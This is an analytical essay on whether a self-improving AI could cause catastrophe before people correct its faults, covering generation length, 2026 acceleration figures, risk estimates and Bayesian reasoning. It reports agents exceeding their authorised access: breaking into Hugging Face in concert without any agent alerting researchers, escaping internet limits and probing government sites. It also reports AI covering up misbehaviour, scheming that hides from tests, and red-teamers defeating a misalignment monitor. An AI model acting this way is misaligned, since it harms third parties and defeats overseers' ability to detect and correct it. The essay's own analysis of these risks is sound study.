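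In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't repeat the first test of an AI that can take power. If the AI turns out to seek power, it will succeed, and nobody will be left in a position to correct the mistake. Tests on weaker systems can't fully replace this one, because a system that can't take over is in a different situation from one that can. Yudkowsky has compared this to raising a dragon in a city. People may learn a lot from the baby dragon, but once it can defeat the army, they depend on those lessons still being true. He thinks this applies whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up.

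Some alignment researchers accept that the decisive test can't be repeated but think earlier failures can still teach us something. A method that works in one situation won't necessarily fail in another just because the two differ. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. To argue that a safety method will probably fail, one has to identify a difference that would make it fail.

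Scheming is the best candidate for a fault that testing would miss, because a schemer's good behaviour in tests is very little evidence of what it will do once it is strong enough to take power. If an AI isn't hiding anything, its early mistakes are much more informative. For example, an AI that overestimates the safety of its designs will probably make that mistake in a sealed test tank before it makes it in a river, and developers could correct the fault at the tank stage.

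A self-improving AI may face many decisive tests, because each generation could gain a power that no earlier one had. Suppose ten generations each gain such a power, and the first use of each carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. If developers learn nothing from one generation that makes the next safer, the total risk is about 18 per cent. If each success teaches them enough to halve the next risk, the total is about 4 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the total risk depends on whether lessons carry over. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that no test of a new power can be repeated, but the risk could still be fairly low if earlier tests were a good guide to later ones.

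Yudkowsky doubts that developers would make good use of an opportunity to learn from weaker systems, even if they had one. He argues that the opportunity won't help if they are in too much of a hurry to learn from it.

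## Whether people would notice and correct errors in time

Yudkowsky's worry about hurried developers belongs to a wider argument about correction. Faults in an early generation are survivable if people find and fix them while the AI is still weak. The danger is that the faults will last longer than the weakness does:

1. Early generations have faults that would be dangerous in a more powerful system.
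2. Self-improvement shortens each generation more than it shortens the time people need to find and fix a fault.
3. Competition discourages developers from stopping to look.

If all three premises are true, faults will pass to successors before anyone finds them, and one of those successors may be powerful enough for a fault to cause a catastrophe. The fault could be a gap in knowledge rather than a bad goal, like the river AI's ignorance of living things.

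### Correction time and generation length

Whether people correct a fault in time depends on how long they take compared with the length of a generation, the time between one version of the AI and the next. Suppose one version of the river AI stops consulting biologists, and people find this out after 60 days. No successor inherits the fault if a generation takes six months, but six successors do if it takes ten days.

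Nobody knows in advance how long a fault will stay hidden. If people have the same chance of finding it every day and take D days on average, the chance that it survives a generation lasting L days is

e^(−L/D).

If D is 60, a fault has about a 5 per cent chance of outlasting a six-month generation and about an 85 per cent chance of outlasting a ten-day one. It has about a 19 per cent chance of outlasting ten generations of ten days each.

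After people find a fault, they still have to trace its cause, repair it and check every system that may have inherited it. If the third version of an AI wrote the fourth's training material, repairing the third does not fix the fourth. Each faulty successor needs its own repair, and the newest may already be building the next version.

Longer generations aren't automatically safer, because a developer can take one large step instead of several small ones. It therefore helps to measure how much more capable the AI becomes while a fault stays hidden. If research doubles in speed, a fault that takes people 60 days to find lasts through as much progress as used to take 120 days.

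### How much AI research AI now does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is one of the fullest accounts from a developer. In it, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'.

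These agents still depended heavily on people. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people chose which ideas to pursue. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't increase as fast as agent use. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

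Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that AI led 26 per cent of its research in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is a rough guide at best. Anthropic had earlier written in *When AI builds itself* that AI was not yet building its own successors without human help, and that this was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

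The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

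Part of the estimate rests on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If we simply divide the extra speed in that proportion, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, instead of twice as fast.

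These numbers are uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and making individuals faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

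An earlier estimate by one METR researcher depended heavily on its assumptions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

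Outsiders also can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to check, but agreed with many of its conclusions.

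*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but a reader of the public version could easily have imagined a much lower figure.

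### Will generations keep getting shorter?

If AI doubles the speed of research and the speedup then stops growing, the time between generations shortens once and stays at its new length. It keeps shortening only if each new system speeds up research by more than the next improvement gets harder.

Suppose each system makes research s times as fast as its predecessor did, and the next improvement takes d times as much work. Each generation then takes d/s times as long as the one before. If s is 1.5 and d is 1.2, each generation is a fifth shorter than the last. Starting from 180 days, the sixth generation takes 59 days, so a fault that takes 60 days to find would begin to reach successors about 20 months after the process started. Any number of generations would take less than 900 days in total.

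If we swap the two numbers, each generation takes a quarter longer than the last, and the sixth takes about 549 days. People would have more and more time to find faults, even though AI was still helping to build AI.

Both cases might count as recursive self-improvement, depending on the definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* studies simple models in which AI speeds up AI research, and two of the nine economists who wrote it noted for METR (2026) that very different definitions of the term had caused a lot of confusion. Anthropic's doubling is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but weaker evidence that s will stay above d, because it covers one company and about one year.

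METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. A more cautious September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to a report that month in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

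Others expect friction to keep progress from accelerating sharply. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* agrees that models are becoming central to the development of new models, but expects more computers and agents to also bring more waste and repetition, making progress closer to linear than exponential. Ramez Naam's September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

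This kind of friction is common in research and will probably slow progress. But recent forecasts have underestimated the speed-up. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. If the people who study the subject most closely can be surprised within a year, developers and governments can't safely assume they will know in advance when generations will become too short for them to notice and correct errors.

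### Who checks the work

Developers can also have less time to correct errors even if the length of a generation stays the same. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now writes code so quickly that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic. The company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process makes the slower parts the new limit.

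Suppose a project needs ten days to write the code and ten to review it. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the project takes 11 days instead of 20, and review takes up ten of the 11. Making the writing even faster would save less than a day, while halving the review would save five. A company racing its competitors would therefore have a strong reason to review less, even if nobody there had become more careless.

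It could also give the review to AI. Kwa mentioned that Claude had checked his mathematics but no second human had. This is harmless in a blog post that says so openly, but it shows how natural relying on AI review has become. AI reviewers can read far more than people can, and they might catch faults that tired people miss. But they may share the faults of the system they are checking. Two reviewers that each miss one error in ten will together miss one in 100 if their mistakes are independent, but still one in ten if they miss the same errors.

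A more ambitious hope is that AI will do alignment research. OpenAI pointed out that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. If such systems shortened correction time as fast as they shortened generations, the ratio of the two would stay the same and the argument's second premise would be false. This is probably the strongest reply to the argument, and developers would have good reason to try automating safety research.

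But AI has so far helped most with tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks. A researcher can find out within hours whether a new model scores higher on a mathematics test. It is much harder to tell whether the model would behave well with powers it doesn't yet have. Automated researchers also can't speed up slow physical tests, such as trials of a microbe in a sealed tank. OpenAI acknowledged that it can't assume safety research will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

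Tests of monitoring systems have found many flaws. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned agents, and had discovered a number of new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found several. Correction should work this way, with people deliberately searching for flaws so that they can be fixed. But in the same month, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, which would make D longer for the faults that matter most.

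### How long people took to find the faults of 2026

Several failures in 2026 provide evidence of how quickly people notice errors. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their computer security skills. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026. In an investigation published the same month, METR concluded that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

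On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly. The Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April and that malware from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is for security specialists, drew attention to another of Anthropic's failures, a gap in the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous content. The gap had lasted 11 months before Anthropic disclosed it. The company then raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though still to no higher than "low".

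In September (on the 20th, according to the Press Trust of India), an OpenAI agent got past the limits on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

| Failure in 2026 | When it happened | Company knew by | Public by | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack) | Break-in at another company |
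| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | 30 July | 30 July | Three organisations breached |
| Gap in Anthropic's classifiers | Over 11 months | 14 August | 14 August | Weaker protection than Anthropic believed |
| OpenAI agent in training | 20 September | 25 September | 25 September | Unauthorised outside contact |

None of this harm came close to a catastrophe, but how long the problems took to find is more worrying. The victim of a break-in may notice it, and Hugging Face went public with the attack four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. A gap in a safeguard harms nobody until someone exploits it, and this one lasted 11 months. Four cases are too few for a reliable average, but it seems likely that people find obvious faults in days and hidden ones in months.

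According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026, or roughly one every five or six weeks. At that rate, a fault like the classifier gap would remain while eight or nine more models finished training.

This comparison has limits. A company can train several models at once, so the earlier of these three models may not have helped build the later ones. The gap was also in a safeguard around the models, so later models wouldn't automatically have inherited it. But a fault in the models themselves, if it had no obvious signs, could easily take as long to find.

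Outside review has been slow by the same measure. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On 5 November, 16 weeks after that cutoff, METR published its review of the report's section on automated research. By then two more models had finished training. METR's reviews do find problems. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because a survey of staff provided little evidence. But a careful review that comes 16 weeks later is too slow when there is a new model every six weeks, even though it would have been quick enough for one model a year.

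### What developers did next

Developers did stop some of their work after a failure became obvious. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training system, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Most of its experiments in that period with Astra-class models, its most capable, were meant to test safety and security improvements.

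Anthropic wrote in an August 2026 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

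These decisions are evidence against the third premise, at least in its strongest form, that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a planned release even though it had competitors and a valuable product.

But stopping work on one model doesn't necessarily slow a company down. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra further because the model might have had critical hacking abilities. In the training that OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models used 59.2 per cent less computing power over the following week, while other models used 17.2 per cent more. The increase made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, so the total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI concluded that when new controls restrict one use of computing power, researchers will naturally find another.

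This may still have made people safer, if the other models were less dangerous. But it offers less reassurance that people would correct errors in time, because they would have had to examine the restricted model while work on the others went faster.

Competition between companies creates the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one developer alone would only change who was ahead, and proposed a system in which developers in several countries could slow down or stop together and verify that the others had done so. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve AI more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist,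 Jakub Pachocki, had called that same month for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

Amodei made his appeal for a slowdown while METR was still examining his company, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* covers both. A company can, without contradiction, want everyone to slow down and refuse to do it alone, but if every company takes that position, none will slow down until they reach an agreement.

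### Warnings in time, or a rising hazard

An optimist can see the failures of 2026 as evidence that people notice and correct errors in time. AI agents did things their makers hadn't authorised, people found out, and the companies improved their controls before any agent could do much worse. Other industries have become safer in this way.

A pessimist can see the same failures as early signs that the hazard is rising with each generation. Earlier systems couldn't have broken into another company's network, however badly their makers had set up the test. OpenAI tightened its controls after July, but the September agent still got past its restrictions, so the first correction hadn't removed the whole problem.

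Counting incidents alone can't settle the matter. OpenAI's agents were doing far more work by August than at the start of the year, so we would expect more failures even if each hour of work had become no riskier. Companies were also looking harder for failures after July, which would raise the count too. But if the river AI works three times as many hours at the same risk per hour, the danger to someone living downstream is still about three times as high.

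It would be more informative to know whether the same kind of failure returns after developers think they have fixed it, and whether they find each new one sooner. The September incident was smaller than the July one, and OpenAI stopped the affected training run, which is some evidence for optimism. The 11-month gap is evidence for pessimism, because nothing during that time forced anyone to look. I think the record shows that developers will respond to a failure that is visible, embarrassing and limited. It provides much less evidence about how they would handle the kind of fault the argument concerns, which shows no signs until the system is powerful.

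### People who want to do harm

The faults discussed so far are ones that everybody would want to correct. But people could also deliberately use the AI to do harm before it became stable. Goertzel worried about this more than about the AI itself. A perfectly obedient AI would give no protection, because it would follow harmful orders too.

Protecting people from misuse depends on preparing a defence before a dangerous ability spreads. Suppose a leading developer's AI becomes able to design a deadly microbe, and two years later anyone can get a system that good. If governments need 18 months to prepare detectors and vaccines, they finish six months early. But if AI progress doubles in speed and the preparations don't, the ability spreads after one year and governments finish six months late. AI could speed up the design of a vaccine too, but people would still have to test it, build factories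 and persuade others to take it.

Because of the gap in its classifiers, Anthropic relied for 11 months on a protection that was weaker than it thought. Classifiers are one of the ways developers keep dangerous help from people who ask for it, and they have to work all the time because an attacker needs them to fail only once.

People could also use AI to take power. A company's most capable models may never have been used by anyone outside it. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. A company may have good reasons to keep such a model private, including that it is too dangerous to release, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice if a small group of insiders, or a government, begins using the model to gain control over everyone else. METR could examine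 Anthropic's data only because the company invited it in, and Anthropic then decided what METR could publish. If such a group took lasting control while the AI was still unstable, the path claim would be true even though the AI had done exactly what it was told.

Fast progress makes war more likely for a similar reason. Suppose a government believes that a rival's AI will be decisive in two months, but its inspectors would need six months to check. It has to decide whether to attack without knowing if it is right. The verification Anthropic proposed might reduce this danger, but only if inspectors could work faster than the AI systems improved.

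There are no statistics for estimating these risks in a self-improving AI, but the risks add to the total hazard, and developers can't remove them by correcting the AI.

### If adoption is slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new methods. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes can kill, since hospitals and power companies have good reasons to be careful. If a hospital takes three years to approve a model, releasing a new one every six weeks would make little difference to it.

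In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the blogger technologik argued that AI developers want customers and governments to permit and adopt their systems, and that building models faster would not remove the obstacles to this. He considered these obstacles structural and thought they weighed strongly against the more explosive accounts of self-improvement.

If they are right, the time it takes to correct errors should be compared with how quickly institutions adopt new versions. Suppose the river AI's makers produce a new version every ten days, but the river authority accepts one only every two years. A fault that takes 60 days to find would then usually be found before the faulty version ran anything, and the versions in between would never leave the company. This is a serious objection to the second premise, and it fits the way most institutions behave.

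Human correction is weaker against harm that doesn't depend on adoption. METR argued in January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before their public release, and the failures of 2026 confirmed this. The river AI needed somebody to give it a laboratory, which a cautious authority might have refused for years. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need any customer's permission, because they were already running on their developer's computers.

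## Existing estimates and the evidence a significant chance would need

So far I have had to invent the figures to calculate the risk of catastrophe on the path. But many people have published estimates of the risk from AI, and one of them might be usable, depending on which risk they were estimating.

### What people have estimated

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave one of the most carefully explained estimates. He split the danger into six premises about what will happen by 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

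1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or political strategy (65 per cent).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use these systems (80 per cent).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
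4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion (65 per cent).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95 per cent).

The product of these probabilities is about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Doubling either of the 40 per cent figures would raise the product that much.

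He paid less attention than some other writers to recursive self-improvement. His fifth premise also requires the loss of power to be permanent, so if the river microbe killed a third of humanity and the survivors rebuilt, his estimate would exclude that catastrophe. It would include an AI that settled on hostile goals and then ruled forever, even though the catastrophe would come after the AI had become stable. His estimate therefore overlaps with the path claim only where an AI takes power permanently while it is still changing.

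The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) concerns deaths instead. Between 19 May and 10 June, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It also asked how likely this would be if progress by 2030 were slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, or rapid, producing AI that could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The table shows the median answers. The medians for the question without a scenario come from the Greek news site Insider.gr, which drew on a Bloomberg article.

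| Forecasters and scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no scenario | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The river microbe would count here, and so would a plague that terrorists designed with an AI that never improved itself. A takeover that killed nobody would not count. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one on this scale could happen.

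The answers for rapid progress also suggest a hazard of roughly 0.2 per cent a year until 2050 and roughly 0.1 per cent a year for the rest of the century, as we would expect if a dangerous period eventually ended. But medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, and the experts may simply have chosen round numbers.

The panel's record gives some reason to look at the higher figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI's benchmark scores rose faster than most of the panel expected. If the panel is still underestimating progress, its forecasts that assume rapid progress may be the most relevant. However, panelists who misjudged how fast AI would improve on programming tests could still be right about the chance of mass death.

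Readers also need to check which question the panel answered. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a question about what share of the 2030 panel would call AI progress rapid. The institute's report presented the answers as if they were probabilities of rapid progress.

The news site Cybernews did ask about self-improving AI, in a survey of 103 AI researchers conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8 per cent found it not plausible at all. These answers don't give a probability of catastrophe, because a major risk may not lead to one and "very plausible" has no fixed numerical meaning. Someone who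 put the chance of mass death at 2 per cent could have given the same answer as someone who put it at 60 per cent.

Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reported that more than four in ten of these researchers gave an AI catastrophe this century a probability of at least 10 per cent. That question covered every kind of AI catastrophe, and the researchers most often chose malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years. Nearly half also expected AI to be good for humanity overall. A researcher who believed the path claim could consistently expect this while giving catastrophe a probability of at least 10 per cent.

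In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety research teams, publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. (Insider.gr reported the statement without naming him.) The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported this without a figure. Both men know these systems far better than most people do, but neither statement distinguishes a catastrophe before the AI becomes stable from a stable outcome that is itself catastrophic. It can also be hard to know how literally to take such numbers, because inside a laboratory 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*,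 2026).

Researchers' estimates vary widely. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said too little was known to estimate it.

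The researchers who agree to answer surveys may not be typical either. Half of those in an earlier survey by AI Impacts gave at least a 5 per cent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. But Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already expected doom. If many others declined for the same reason, the survey exaggerated how worried the field was.

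Bales and colleagues cite Thorstad, one of the sceptics, as questioning whether the risk is large enough to take seriously even as an unlikely possibility. He argues that an AI might find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it, which is an objection to Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises.

Nearly all these figures concern catastrophe from AI in general, and none isolates the path claim. To convert one, we would need to know what share of the catastrophes would result from self-improvement and happen before the AI was stable. The experts' 10 per cent by 2100 would become 5 per cent if that share were half, and 0.5 per cent if it were a twentieth. We would then have to add the probability of a permanent loss of control that killed few people, which the institute's question leaves out.

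### Multiplying premises

We could instead apply Carlsmith's method directly to the path claim. Suppose it needs four premises: some generation has a dangerous fault, it also has the power to kill billions, nobody corrects the fault in time, and the fault then causes a catastrophe before the AI becomes stable. If each has a probability of 0.7, given the ones before it, the result is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24.

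But someone without good evidence for 0.7 might only be willing to say that each probability lies between 0.3 and 0.9. The result could then be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.66, a range that includes the views of most optimists and most pessimists.

In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen did a similar exercise. He estimated the probability that, within 100 years, people would build machines of human-level intelligence that rapidly made themselves far more intelligent and transformed the world beyond recognition. He allowed 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the first two steps and 0.2 to 0.9 for the third, which gave an overall probability between 0.2 per cent and just over 70 per cent. Narrower ranges, which he considered more moderate, gave roughly 1 to 50 per cent.

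Nielsen chose these limits because he thought nobody understood intelligence well enough to be more confident. He cited an experiment in which people who were completely certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time. His advice to avoid extreme probabilities is sensible for a single question, but it causes trouble when someone multiplies many probabilities together.

One commenter on his essay pointed out that the answer would then depend on how many steps he listed. Nielsen replied that splitting a step in two makes no mathematical difference, because the probabilities of the two parts multiply to give the probability of the whole. The commenter agreed, but said that anyone following Nielsen's approach would give each new part its own range of 0.2 to 0.9, which would make the combined range 0.04 to 0.81 without any new information. Nielsen's mathematics is correct,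 but I think people do tend to fill in such lists the way the commenter described.

Splitting a claim into steps can therefore make it look improbable. A conclusion that needs ten steps has a probability of only 35 per cent even if each step has a probability of 90 per cent. A pessimist can do the reverse by listing what has to go right. If a safe path requires developers to find the faults, agree to stop, repair every successor and keep the system away from criminals, and each has a probability of 70 per cent, the probability of safety is only 24 per cent and that of catastrophe is 76 per cent. There is no correct number of steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides an argument much like Carlsmith's into different steps, with a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

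The premises may also depend on one another. Suppose there is an even chance that making AI safe is hard, and that each of the four premises has a probability of 0.9 if it is hard and 0.5 if it is easy. Each premise then has an average probability of 0.7, but the chance that all four are true is about 36 per cent, compared with 24 per cent if the premises were independent.

Carlsmith avoided this mistake by making each premise conditional on the earlier ones, but that is hard to do well. To judge his fifth premise, we have to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. Governments in that world would probably be much more willing to shut AI systems down than they are today, and the systems would also be much more capable.

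A single chain of premises also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith said his report dealt with one very specific worry among many. Before it became stable, a self-improving AI might lose its caution, release something it doesn't understand, or provoke a war without doing anything wrong. If three independent routes each had a 10 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 27 per cent.

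Carlsmith called his own estimate "highly-unstable" and hoped mainly to make debate more productive. His method helps with that, because two people who agree on every premise except the third know what to investigate. Kruel asked for a similar formula in 2010, and the objection he received still applies, because multiplying made-up numbers doesn't turn them into evidence.

### What a clean record proves

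One kind of evidence is the number of generations that have passed without a catastrophe. Suppose an AI has safely gone through ten generations, each with the same hazard h. The probability of such a record is (1 − h)^10, which is 5 per cent when h is about 26 per cent. A higher hazard would make that record quite surprising, so 26 per cent is the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. The true hazard could be far lower, but ten generations are too few to show it.

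As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the hazard per generation is about three divided by the number of safe generations, so bringing it down to 1 per cent would take about 300 safe generations. A hazard of 1 per cent per generation would still add up to a risk of about 30 per cent over the next 35 generations.

These limits also hold only if later generations resemble earlier ones. If the first eleven versions of the river AI never had a laboratory, their clean record is almost no evidence about what the twelfth will do with one. Only generations that had the power to cause a catastrophe should count toward the limits.

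By that standard, there is hardly any record yet. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, reported that AI was already automating significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successors. As far as the public knows, then, there have been no safe generations of AI systems that fully design their successors. And if a catastrophe would kill everyone, nobody could examine a record that included one.

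### What an incident adds

We may be able to learn more from incidents that fall short of catastrophe. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance to a catastrophe on the path, then hears that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for changing the estimate:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the incident if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of the incident if the path is safe).

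A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance of seeing such an incident by now if catastrophe was coming. The new estimate then depends on how likely the incident was if catastrophe was not coming.

| Chance of the incident on a safe path | New probability of catastrophe on the path |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 5% | 67% |

These inputs are all invented, but people who disagree about the incidents of 2026 often seem to disagree about the first column. One person may think companies running huge numbers of agents in hastily built tests were bound to have a break-in, even if they would later fix the problem, so the incidents barely change this person's estimate.

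Another reader may find the details alarming. According to the National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*, the agents knew they should not cheat, and none of them alerted a researcher. On a safe path, we might expect at least one of the 1,200 agents to report the others. But copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so their silence is much weaker evidence than silence from 1,200 people would be.

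Several incidents can also look like more evidence than they are. If three independent incidents were each three times as likely on the way to catastrophe as on a safe path, the estimate would rise from 10 to 75 per cent. If the same badly designed testing system caused all three, the second and third should hardly change the estimate.

Agreeing about the evidence may not bring people's estimates closer either. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that paired people worried about AI with sceptics. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. If both groups accepted that an incident was three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not, they should move to about 43 per cent and 0.36 per cent. The gap between them in percentage points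 would widen even though they agreed about the incident.

The project looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would reduce the disagreement. The median pair of participants disagreed by 22.7 percentage points, and one of the best questions was expected to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points. This suggests that settling the dispute will require better tests than events that would happen anyway.

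### What would support a significant chance

I count a chance of at least 1 per cent as significant. Showing that the risk of catastrophe before the AI becomes stable is at least that high would require lower limits for the quantities that determine it. Five kinds of evidence would help.

The first is a measurement of drift across generations. Researchers could set up a chain of AI systems in a sealed environment, with each designing the next, and leave any faults unrepaired. They would test each generation for the same cautious habits, such as asking before taking an irreversible action. They would need many chains, because one might go wrong by chance. If most of 20 chains lost these habits within ten generations, the argument from drift would be much stronger. Existing experiments mostly followed a single system as it retrained itself or kept notes.

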